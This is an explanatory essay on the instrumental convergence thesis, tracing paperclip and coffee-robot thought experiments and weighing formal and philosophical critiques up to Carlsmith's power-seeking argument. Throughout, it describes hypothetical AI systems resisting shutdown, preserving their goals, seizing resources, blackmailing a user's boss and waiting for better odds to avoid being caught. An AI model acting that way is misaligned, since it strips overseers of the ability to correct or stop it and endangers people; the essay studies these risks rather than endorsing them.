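# Instrumental convergence: from runaway-optimiser stories to a rigorous argument

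## The stories and the claim they illustrate

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would pursue many of the same means. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants a bigger yacht both have a use for money, and both need to stay alive. On this view, an AI system with a goal of its own would be more likely to achieve that goal, whatever it was, if nobody switched the system off and if it had more computers, energy and raw material. People who worry about advanced AI rely heavily on this idea because it would mean that a machine could become dangerous without anybody giving it a dangerous goal.

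Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else it wants. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Most people first meet the thesis through a runaway-optimiser scenario, a story in which a capable AI pursues one simple goal without limit and destroys what people value as a side effect. A handful of these stories come up repeatedly.

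### Who told which story

People usually attribute the oldest story to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. Someone sets a machine to work on the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and the machine takes over the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers for the job. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write only that Minsky "once suggested" the idea. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says it "possibly originates" with him.

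Minsky (1984) published the underlying worry, without mentioning the Riemann hypothesis, in the *Society of Mind* version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He warned against leaving the choice of means to any servant, human or program. He thought that the more methods we leave open, the more we expose ourselves to accidents that we notice too late, as in the tales of Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He kept the phrase "ultimate risk" for goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. With those, the slightest careless accident in the design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

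The story does appear in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design document usually dated to 2001. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation devoted to advanced AI. In his version, the AI turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity along the way. He told the story partly to argue that it was implausible. An AI that took on the proof as a favour to someone would have wider goals to check its plan against, and an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that people object. He thought it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" for the builders to cause the catastrophe, because they would have to make the proof a final goal in its own right, perhaps the only one.

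The paperclip maximiser is much better known. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper on superintelligence. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first used the example to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. We can imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers creates the same machine by accident. They make a big mistake in its goal system, and it starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

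The AI that manages production in a factory first appeared in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whereas nobody in the 2003 paper asks for paperclips. In an interview that same year, Bostrom said the AI would do better without people, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips.

Yudkowsky has a claim to the example as well. According to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the discussion site he founded, he first mentioned it on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of futurists; the post dates from March 2003. He has since complained that people drew the wrong lesson. Readers tend to suppose that someone told the AI to make paperclips, so that the moral is to be careful what you ask for. Alignment researchers call this an outer alignment failure: people specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says that he meant an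 inner alignment failure, in which people aim at some other goal and the AI's internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary from a human point of view. (Hence a newer name, the squiggle maximiser, after tiny molecular squiggles that no customer would order.)

He has also said that if we hand the future to just any superintelligence, even very broad-minded people might find the state of the world it ranks highest almost worthless. This is compatible with his inner-alignment account, which explains how the system acquires the odd goal rather than how little we would value the result. But he gave that account in 2022, nearly two decades after the original post, and Bostrom doesn't specify in his paper exactly how the programmers went wrong.

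Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells a more domestic story about a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. Nobody has programmed the robot to value its own existence, but it has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. As Russell told *Vanity Fair* in 2017, "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". He repeated the example in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers. In another example from the book, people ask a superintelligent system for a cure for cancer. It reads the literature, proposes millions of candidate compounds, and gives every living person tumours so that it can run all the trials at once.

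Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI research, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and measure success by how well the machine achieves it. Almost everyone wants a cure for cancer, for example, but that objective leaves out everything else they want.

### Utility, reward and policy

All these machines choose means to an end. To reason about such choices with any care one needs to put numbers on them, and decision theorists do that with a utility function: a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it has to weigh the possibilities. For each option it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility:

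EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an option, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest sum over all possible outcomes.

Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips in existence on Friday. It can run its one press, which will certainly make 1,000, or it can spend the first days of the week trying to get a second press. The attempt works with probability 0.8 and leads to 2,000 paperclips; if it fails, the week is lost and there are none. Running the one press has an expected utility of 1,000, while trying for the second has 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 1,600, so the maximiser tries for the second. The second press is an instrumental goal in the exact sense, because the machine pursues it even though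 its utility function doesn't mention presses.

If the chance of success falls to 0.4, however, the sum drops to 800, and the same machine, with the same final goal, leaves the second press alone. More equipment would still be useful to it, but trying to get more is no longer worth the risk.

Reinforcement learning is a method of training AI systems by trial and error. The designers write a reward function, which scores the states the system reaches, and training adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores well. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. An optimal policy earns the most reward possible, usually with a discount that makes later reward count for less.

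Suppose the coffee robot gets 10 points for arriving at the desk with a cup of coffee and nothing for anything else. A policy of going straight from the hall to the desk earns 0, while a policy of first picking up coffee in the kitchen earns 10 (a little less with a discount). The optimal policy therefore goes through the kitchen, although being there earns nothing. If someone switches the robot off in the kitchen, it never earns the 10 points, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, as in Russell's story.

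A system's reward function is different from its utility function, though a good deal of writing on the subject conflates them. People use the reward function to score behaviour during training, while a utility function describes what the agent pursues. The two differ in Yudkowsky's own account of the paperclip maximiser, where the designers reward one thing and get an agent that pursues another.

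### The same means for different ends

The general claim behind the stories is perhaps easiest to see in an example without AI. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with much on AI alignment, begins with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveller doesn't know what the structure is for, but can fairly guess that somebody built it for some purpose, because moving matter and energy efficiently is useful for an enormous range of purposes.

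A machine that makes paperclips and one that makes diamonds have goals with almost nothing in common, but both need matter and energy. So does a benevolent superintelligence that wants a flourishing civilisation. Even a machine that only wants to keep one button pressed for as long as possible has a use for a fortress around the button and a store of energy to keep the fortress in repair. None of them needs to value resources for their own sake. The Arbital entry compares this to people on aeroplanes, who have nearly all bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they love buying tickets.

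The claim is about what happens by default, so it allows exceptions. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips without using superconductors will not use superconductors.

Yudkowsky set out most of this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He wrote that some subgoals are convergent across many possible final goals and "will pop up even if not designed"; his most obvious example was gaining personal effectiveness. He acknowledged that survival is of no further use to an agent once it has achieved a one-time goal that nothing can undo, and that a mind whose goal is to end itself won't try to survive at all. He also didn't think convergence necessarily prevented anyone from building a friendly AI. He thought a designer could welcome some convergent subgoals, such as curiosity and self-enhancement, but should avoid others, including preserving the AI's current final goals and converting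 human bodies into computronium.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the idea widely known with his list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His opening example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took special care, he argued, even this robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it, not a hunger or urge. He argued that AIs would seek resources because all computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, and "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources".

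Bostrom drew up a list of his own in 2012 and repeated it in *Superintelligence*. The two lists match closely.

| What the agent would seek | Omohundro (2008) | Bostrom (2012, 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| To go on existing | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| To keep its present goals | Preserving the utility function; preventing "counterfeit utility" | Goal-content integrity |
| To think and choose better | Self-improvement; rationality | Cognitive enhancement |
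| To have better tools | No separate entry | Technological perfection |
| To have more to work with | Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Resource acquisition |

An agent gets counterfeit utility when it tampers with its own measure of success, so that the measure reads high but the world hasn't changed. Most of the other entries are self-explanatory, but goal preservation needs explaining because people change their minds about what matters and often think themselves better for it. Bostrom had already given the reasoning in 2003. If your top goal is X, and turning yourself into someone who wants Y would make X less likely, then the change is a mistake as judged by your current goal. He presented this as good news, since it means a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on not to get rid of its friendliness. A paperclip maximiser would keep its goal for the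 same reason. He limited the argument to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and remarked that human beings may not have one.

Neither list has an entry for "power", which became the umbrella term later, as researchers looked for what the entries had in common. Power is roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and money, computers, better technology and continued existence all increase it. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined that ability mathematically in work that began to circulate in 2019, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith then framed his long report on existential risk from AI around "power-seeking". Other formal definitions exist, and they do not agree. The word also fits some entries better than others. Resources are an obvious case of power, whereas goal preservation has more to do with what an agent will use its power for than with how much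 it has.

### Why intelligence doesn't settle the goal

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. It contradicts a common reaction to the paperclip story, that anything so clever would surely see how pointless paperclips are. Bostrom named the thesis in later work, but in 2003 he had already called it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary goal. He thought a superintelligence would be better than we are at answering moral questions, to the extent that reasoning and evidence can answer them. Whether it would act on the answers depends on the motives its designers gave it.

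The case for worry needs both theses, and either one alone gives little cause for concern. If orthogonality is true but convergence is false, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but for all we know it would use only the wire we gave it and leave us alone. If convergence is true but great intelligence always brings good values, advanced machines would protect their existence and accumulate resources in order to look after us. If both theses are true, a very capable machine could have a final goal that has nothing to do with people, and pursuing it would give the machine reason to acquire resources that people need and to stop them from interfering.

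The orthogonality thesis is that certain combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, but it doesn't establish how often they would occur in the machines people actually build. The convergence thesis is meant to fill part of this gap, because if most goals lead to the same dangerous means, it matters less which goal a machine ends up with. But each story follows one machine with one goal down one path, while the thesis is about most goals and what agents would in fact do. Critics say the stories have been used in place of an argument that nobody has given. What must be added to such a story to make it an argument?

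## What a story shows and what it leaves unargued

The paperclip story ends with the Earth, the people on it and much of space used up. Listing everything that must be true for it to end this way is one way to find out what the story is missing. People who tell it seldom explain why the machine has only one goal, or why nobody stops it. They take at least six premises for granted, and most of these can be a good deal weaker than the usual telling suggests without changing the ending.

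| Premise | In the usual telling | What the ending requires |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | The machine cares about paperclips and nothing else | None of its goals gives people enough weight to protect them |
| No upper limit | More paperclips are always better | Any limit is higher than it could reach while leaving people what they need |
| Maximising | It picks the very best plan | It looks hard enough to find a harmful plan and isn't content with a harmless one |
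| Cheap resources | Taking things costs it next to nothing | Taking is worth more to it, after costs and risks, than trading or doing without |
| No rival | Nobody could stop it | Whoever could stop it acts too late |
| Unnoticed mistake | The designers never see what they have done | They don't put it right while they still can |

The machine has a single goal mostly to make the story vivid. Suppose it also cares about people, so that its utility is the number of paperclips plus *w* for each person alive, and the resources that keep one person alive could otherwise make a million paperclips. The machine spares people if *w* is above a million but not if *w* is below. Adding a goal of keeping people alive therefore saves nobody if its weight is too small, and adding goals unrelated to people, such as making staples or drawing pins, wouldn't help at all.

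The story only works if the machine's goal is hard to satisfy. At about a gram apiece, the whole Earth would make 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips. A machine whose goal is a thousand paperclips has no use for the planet, except perhaps to make surer of reaching a thousand, but one whose goal is 10³⁰ is as dangerous as one with no limit. The machine does not have to find the best possible plan. Making even 1% of the paperclips the Earth could yield would take more matter than the Earth's entire crust contains. But a machine that only aims to beat last year's output might well leave us alone, and whether capable systems maximise anything is a separate question.

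The missing limit also does some work that is easy to overlook. Suppose the machine can make a trillion paperclips by peaceful trade, or can try to seize the whole Earth and end up with none if it fails. If its utility is simply the number of paperclips, the attempt has the higher expected utility as soon as the chance of success is better than about one in six quadrillion. No sane general would attack at those odds. If the goal tops out at two trillion paperclips, however, the same machine needs a better than even chance. So when someone tells the story with an unlimited goal, the costs and risks of taking over more or less drop out of the calculation, and the listener never gets to ask about them. (Even the unlimited machine would prefer to wait for better odds if it could, which would make it harder to catch.)

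Whether anyone can stop the machine is a separate question from what its goals are. If its rivals are strong enough, its attempt fails, though even a failed attempt might be bad enough. The designers needn't be as stupid as Yudkowsky once supposed. They might notice the mistake only once the machine can already resist correction, or notice it in time but continue because a competitor is close behind.

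The paperclips, the human bodies turned into wire and the conquest of space are incidental details. A story about a machine that diverted the power supply to its own computers and left everyone to freeze would make the same point.

### What a story can do by itself

Philosophers often tell stories to show that two things can go together. The paperclip maximiser story combines great intelligence with a silly goal, and we can describe such a machine without any obvious contradiction. This is a modest result, because a story can describe something impossible without listeners noticing. For example, many people could hear about a student who trisects every angle with ruler and compass and not notice that mathematicians have proved it can't be done. The paperclip story is therefore some evidence that the combination is possible, but only until somebody gives a good reason why it isn't.

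People also use the story against the idea that a really clever machine would know better than to care about paperclips. That idea is a claim about all clever machines, so a single counterexample would refute it. But anyone who holds it will reply that the machine in the story can't be so clever, and retelling the story won't change their minds. Bostrom's reason why an agent would keep the goal it has might persuade them. The story is a useful illustration once that reason is given, but the reason doesn't depend on it.

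We can't judge how likely a story's ending is from the story alone. Suppose each of the six premises has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones above it in the table are true. The chance that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Every further detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. The overall danger could still be large, because 12% would be the chance of only the route the story describes, and there may be many others. To estimate the danger, we'd need some idea of how many routes there are and how likely each one is.

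An arts and humanities expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the books of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories" that make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this is no guarantee "that that's actually where the greatest risk lies". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates risk, quotes a harsher *Washington Post* piece from 2023 that dismissed existential risk from AI as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". An idea's origin is poor evidence of whether it is true, but the complaint would be fair if thought experiments were still the only support for this one after twenty years.

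Stories make abstract points memorable, and some critics fear that vivid talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

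The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

They found no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Participants in that study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had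 read.

The first result is more relevant to whether stories stand in for arguments. Five headlines with lead texts leave little room for an argument, but they still moved beliefs about what AI could do by about a quarter of a point. That is a small shift, and Hoes and Gilardi used news items rather than parables. They also didn't compare a story with the same story plus its premises, so their results don't show whether seeing the premises written out would make people more or less worried.

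### Minds with more than one purpose

Some critics think the story begins with a mistaken picture of what a mind is. Heylighen (2026) makes this case in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starting from the question of why living things want anything at all.

Heylighen's answer is that natural selection got rid of organisms that didn't look after themselves. Organisms had to compete for food and mates, so they evolved a drive to acquire resources and dominate rivals, which is why history is so full of wars and coups. AI systems have no such past. Developers and users select them for being useful, which if anything makes them servile. If the power fails in a data centre, a language model stops and does nothing to get the power back. Heylighen concludes that we needn't fear such systems will want to enslave or exterminate us.

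This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious because people are. It doesn't address the instrumental convergence thesis, which doesn't assume a drive to dominate, as Russell's coffee robot shows. Heylighen treats instrumental goals as a separate and "more subtle" problem.

Heylighen also cites several writers, among them the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for the view that turning everything into paperclips could hardly be a sign of intelligence. That's right in one ordinary sense of the word, since we expect intelligent people to have some judgement about what is worth doing. But then we need another word for a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, and we can still worry about that machine. Heylighen doesn't rely much on the point either. He accepts that badly chosen measures of success cause real trouble,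 both in AI systems that exploit loopholes in their scoring and in schools that teach to the test.

Heylighen's main argument is based on the frame problem, which held back early AI. A realistic world has far too many possible sequences of events for any agent to examine them all. He says that chess offers about 30 moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰ or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Any mind that copes with the world must therefore ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant. Living things use their values to do this. Language models get their sense of relevance from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they pick up human values along with it. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production,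 it will look for plausible next steps, and he puts the probability that it suggests using human flesh at zero.

If Heylighen is right, intelligence and values aren't independent in any mind that could actually work, and the story is like the one about the student with the ruler and compass. But chess is a difficult case for his argument. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences and without any human values, unless a goal of winning counts as one. It used rules of thumb about which positions tend to lead to victory to discard hopeless lines of play. So a machine's goal can determine what it treats as relevant. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts depend on the problem and don't obviously carry over to others, and he may be right that they won't work in the open world. But the number of sequences doesn't settle that question. It shows that no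 machine could find the best plan of all, and a machine could be dangerous with a plan that was merely good.

The same goes for his list of obstacles. No paperclip maximiser could remove everything in its way, because hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and other obstacles go on without end, and each remedy would bring new problems (replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal rusts). But it could still deal with the few obstacles that matter most, just as people buy a lock for a factory door without first listing every possible threat to the factory. For a machine with a goal, a person with a hand on the off switch would be quite near the top of the list.

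The example of human flesh has a weakness too. Hardly anyone writes about making paperclips out of people, but many people write about raising money, securing supplies and keeping a company alive when others want to close it. These steps will therefore rank high for a model that chooses steps by plausibility. Heylighen himself imagines an assistant that tries to save its user's job by finding incriminating material to blackmail the boss with. He thinks developers can prevent this with guardrails (training the model to refuse). Perhaps they can, but then the safety depends on the guardrails rather than following from how minds have to work.

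Heylighen is most persuasive on what he calls the unitary optimiser, an agent whose one overriding goal determines everything else it does. No evolved mind has a single goal of this kind. Hunger can make us forget a diet until we have eaten, and an animal stalking its prey may overrule its fear until a twig cracks. Because many separate concerns compete, a plan that is extreme by one standard usually conflicts with another. Heylighen regards this competition as a strength that a superintelligence would keep, because an agent that cared about only one quantity would be too rigid to deal with surprises.

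Heylighen's argument counts against the single goal in the usual story, but less against the weaker premise that the ending requires. A mind with many concerns is safe for us if some of those concerns protect us and are strong enough to outweigh the others. Humans have a rich mixture of concerns, and they have still staged coups and fought wars. Heylighen gives us a reason to doubt that a system built like today's language models would behave like a paperclip maximiser. He allows that a misguided company might force a system to maximise one thing, and he expects a result like King Midas's touch, but he doesn't believe such a system could become powerful enough to destroy us.

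### What an ideal agent can tell us

Many of the formal results on instrumental convergence concern agents that never make a mistake, which makes them even less lifelike than the one in the story. The usual defence is that science often starts with idealised cases. Physics students, for example, learn how balls roll down frictionless slopes before they add friction. If we don't understand what a perfect agent would do with a given goal, we have little hope of understanding an imperfect one.

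A more specific defence is that we can often work out what a superintelligent agent would not do, even when we can't work out in detail what it would do. A beginner has no idea how a grandmaster will open a game, but can safely predict that the grandmaster won't walk into checkmate in two moves. Similarly, we can refute a claim that an ideal agent would follow some policy by pointing to another policy that serves its goal better. Suppose someone says that a paperclip maximiser would keep people alive to trade with them. People can offer their labour, but they need food, land and energy in return. If the machine could easily take those things and make more paperclips with them than it would gain from trade, then keeping people alive isn't its best policy. This refutes the claim without identifying the best policy, but it assumes that the machine could take those things easily, and the storyteller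 normally leaves that assumption out.

The objection is that a simplified model may describe something else altogether. Leaving out friction makes only a small difference to a model of a rolling ball, but it is much less clear that leaving out ignorance makes only a small difference to a model of a mind. The optimal policy for opening a safe with a ten-digit code is to enter the right code at the first attempt, but we learn nothing about burglars from this, because they don't know the code. In a world as complicated as ours, the optimal policy for almost anything may likewise be a list of correct answers that no physical system could compute. Intelligence is largely a matter of managing without such a list, so a theory of agents that already have one could leave out what we want to understand.

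Judging by the examples, I don't think either side is entirely right. Whether results about ideal agents carry over to limited ones depends on how hard the better policy is to find. Nobody can find the ten-digit code by thinking about it, but a child can see that it's easier to fetch coffee when you haven't been switched off. Staying switched on also helps with a vast range of other goals, and a capable machine could presumably see this too. The results should carry over when the better policy is this obvious, provided that the limited agent is pursuing a goal at all.

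### Stories in which we survive

A few philosophers have tried to make better use of stories by describing how humanity might survive AI instead of how AI might destroy it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe four ways that could happen.

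- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful systems.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: the systems become powerful, but destroying us wouldn't serve their goals.
- Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but we reliably detect them and disable them.

They use "destruction" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. AI systems that ran the government and let people get on with their lives would not count. They are considering the next few thousand years.

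A story about destruction may invite the listener to dismiss it as speculative. A sceptic who has to say how humanity survives must commit to an account that may be just as speculative. Kate Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* describes this as a reversal of the normal order, in which we assume that humanity will survive and then ask what might go wrong. The reversal helps expose hidden assumptions, but it is not evidence that we should start by assuming destruction. Whether we should depends on how strong the case is against each way of surviving.

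One clear advantage of the method over the paperclip story is that it leads to a calculation. Cappelen and colleagues treat the four ways of surviving as layers of protection, and we are destroyed only if all four fail. Suppose each layer has an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. To bring it below 1% with four equally good layers, we'd have to be more than 68% confident in each. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how confident in the layers someone must be to call the risk negligible.

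The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may be incomplete. For instance, there might be many superintelligent systems, and the friendly ones might hold the others in check. Leaving out a way of surviving makes the risk look larger than it is, so the method gives only an upper bound. A fifth layer with an even chance of holding would halve the 6% to about 3%. In a December 2025 response to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and add Dung's case to the list, but they doubt that it makes a great difference. They compare the task to listing reasons why a friend might not come to your party. Once you have thought of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, they say, you have probably covered most of them.

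The sharpest criticism concerns alignment, where the argument relies on instrumental convergence. Cappelen and colleagues argue that powerful systems would compete with us for scarce resources and resist our attempts to control them, because power is useful for whatever goals they have. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict need not lead to destruction. Nation-states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but nobody would think this enough to show that they will wipe out humanity. We'd also want to know how they would do it, for example through nuclear weapons and the sort of people who control them.

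Svarc finds the same gap in the appeal to power. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should keep seeking more however much he has. We can't infer from the convergence thesis how much power agents would seek, or what they'd give up to get it. To conclude that an AI system would destroy humanity, we need a further premise, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, the system's best chance of achieving everything it wants, all things considered, is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. He thinks this premise is much less plausible than the convergence thesis, and points out that his opponents never defend it.

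Cappelen and colleagues don't defend it in their response either. They say they are sympathetic to the general point, and that they never meant to prove that alignment will fail, only to argue that its success is less likely. They do question the comparison with states. States keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only between powers of roughly similar strength, and we might have no way to deter a vastly stronger machine. They also suggest that convergence is more dangerous in some surroundings than in others. AI systems have more to gain from seizing power if people constantly destroy and replace them, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals.

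This gives Cappelen and colleagues three things to estimate: the chance that a system seeks power and self-preservation, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both are true. If we put these at 50%, 40% and 20%, for example, the product is 4%. Cappelen and colleagues say they only need to lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points, and estimates like these would be enough. But the 20% is a guess about how often a system that seeks power would go as far as catastrophe, which is what Svarc asked them to argue for.

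## Stating the claim precisely enough to prove

Svarc complained that we can't tell from the convergence thesis how much power an agent would seek. Part of the problem is that the standard definition, which Bostrom gave in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), combines two claims. He called certain instrumental values convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", for many final goals and in many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

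The word "implying" is important because it joins a claim about what would help an agent to a claim about what agents will do. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims about Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. The convergent instrumental value thesis is that Sia would probably find power, technology, resources and so on useful. The instrumental convergence thesis is that it would probably be rational for Sia to pursue them. Only the second thesis bears on how Sia would behave, so any prediction of disaster has to rest on it.

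Gallow's own case shows that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. A billion dollars might help him get what he wants, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and he might well fail. The paperclip machine was in the same position when it left the second press alone after its chance of success fell to 0.4.

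When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire resources, they may mean that having the resources would be useful to it or that pursuing them would be its best course. These claims are easy to confuse. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends the first claim, which is easier to support, and then draws conclusions from the second.

A natural reply is that pursuing power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that Sia's drawbacks are small is assuming something about Sia's desires. He is right about some drawbacks, since whether Sia minds hurting people to get a fortune depends on what it cares about. But a more capable agent also fails less often and finishes sooner, and those advantages depend much less on its goal. Greater ability should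 therefore make power worth pursuing for more goals than it would be for us, though we can't tell from this how many more.

The definition of power matters too. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then more of it is always useful. But so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will use them. What counts as power in this sense also varies with an agent's ends, so Sia could gain some without humanity losing any. If power instead means having more options, it isn't always useful, because choosing among many options takes effort and having more of them than everyone else can cause resentment.

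"Likely" also needs a precise definition. If Sia has *n* acts to choose from, Gallow counts an act as convergent in a weak sense when Sia's chance of choosing it is greater than 1/*n*. With ten acts available, an act with a 15% chance meets this standard, even though there is an 85% chance that Sia will choose a different act.

### How far agents would go

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds the question of degree. He distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before. (Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, has three grades of convergence of his own.)

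- Goal Realisation: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

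Thorstad could use more money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow, by contrast, is put off by what he would have to give up and by the odds of success, both of which might be better for a more capable agent. Better odds wouldn't change Thorstad's mind, because he already assumes he wouldn't be caught.

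The robbery has high expected utility if we count only one of Thorstad's goals, but low expected utility if we count them all, because the harm to others outweighs the money. Showing that power would serve some goal the agent has is therefore not enough to establish Goal Pursuit.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a stronger claim still. Most of us pursue money to some extent, few of us rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take permanent control of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because we would fail, but also because most people find world domination unappealing. But the second reason depends on human values, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems would share them.

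People most often argue for the strongest claim by saying that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning roughly that they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. A system could be dangerous if it treated the disempowerment of humanity as much less bad than it should, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. It could also be dangerous if it valued something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would make up for the loss, which he calls rapid swamping. The machine that valued each living person at *w* paperclips could go wrong in either way, because *w* might be far too low, or *w* might be reasonably high but the number of paperclips it could obtain enormous.

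Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would go this wrong. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, as in Russell's example, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do. Carlsmith (2021) had also already argued, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that the main difficulty is getting systems to pursue what we want for its own sake. He expects capable systems to understand what we want whether or not they are aligned.

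### The claim inside a longer argument

Carlsmith's argument for existential risk has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each assumes the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. The labels in the table are Thorstad's.

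| Premise | What Carlsmith claims | What it needs from convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | Nothing |
| Incentives | They will have strong incentives to do so | Nothing |
| Alignment Difficulty | It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build superficially attractive ones that do | Goal Pursuit |
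| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | Goal Pursuit, to a harmful degree |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |
| Catastrophe | The loss will be an existential catastrophe | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, plus a judgement that the loss is that bad |

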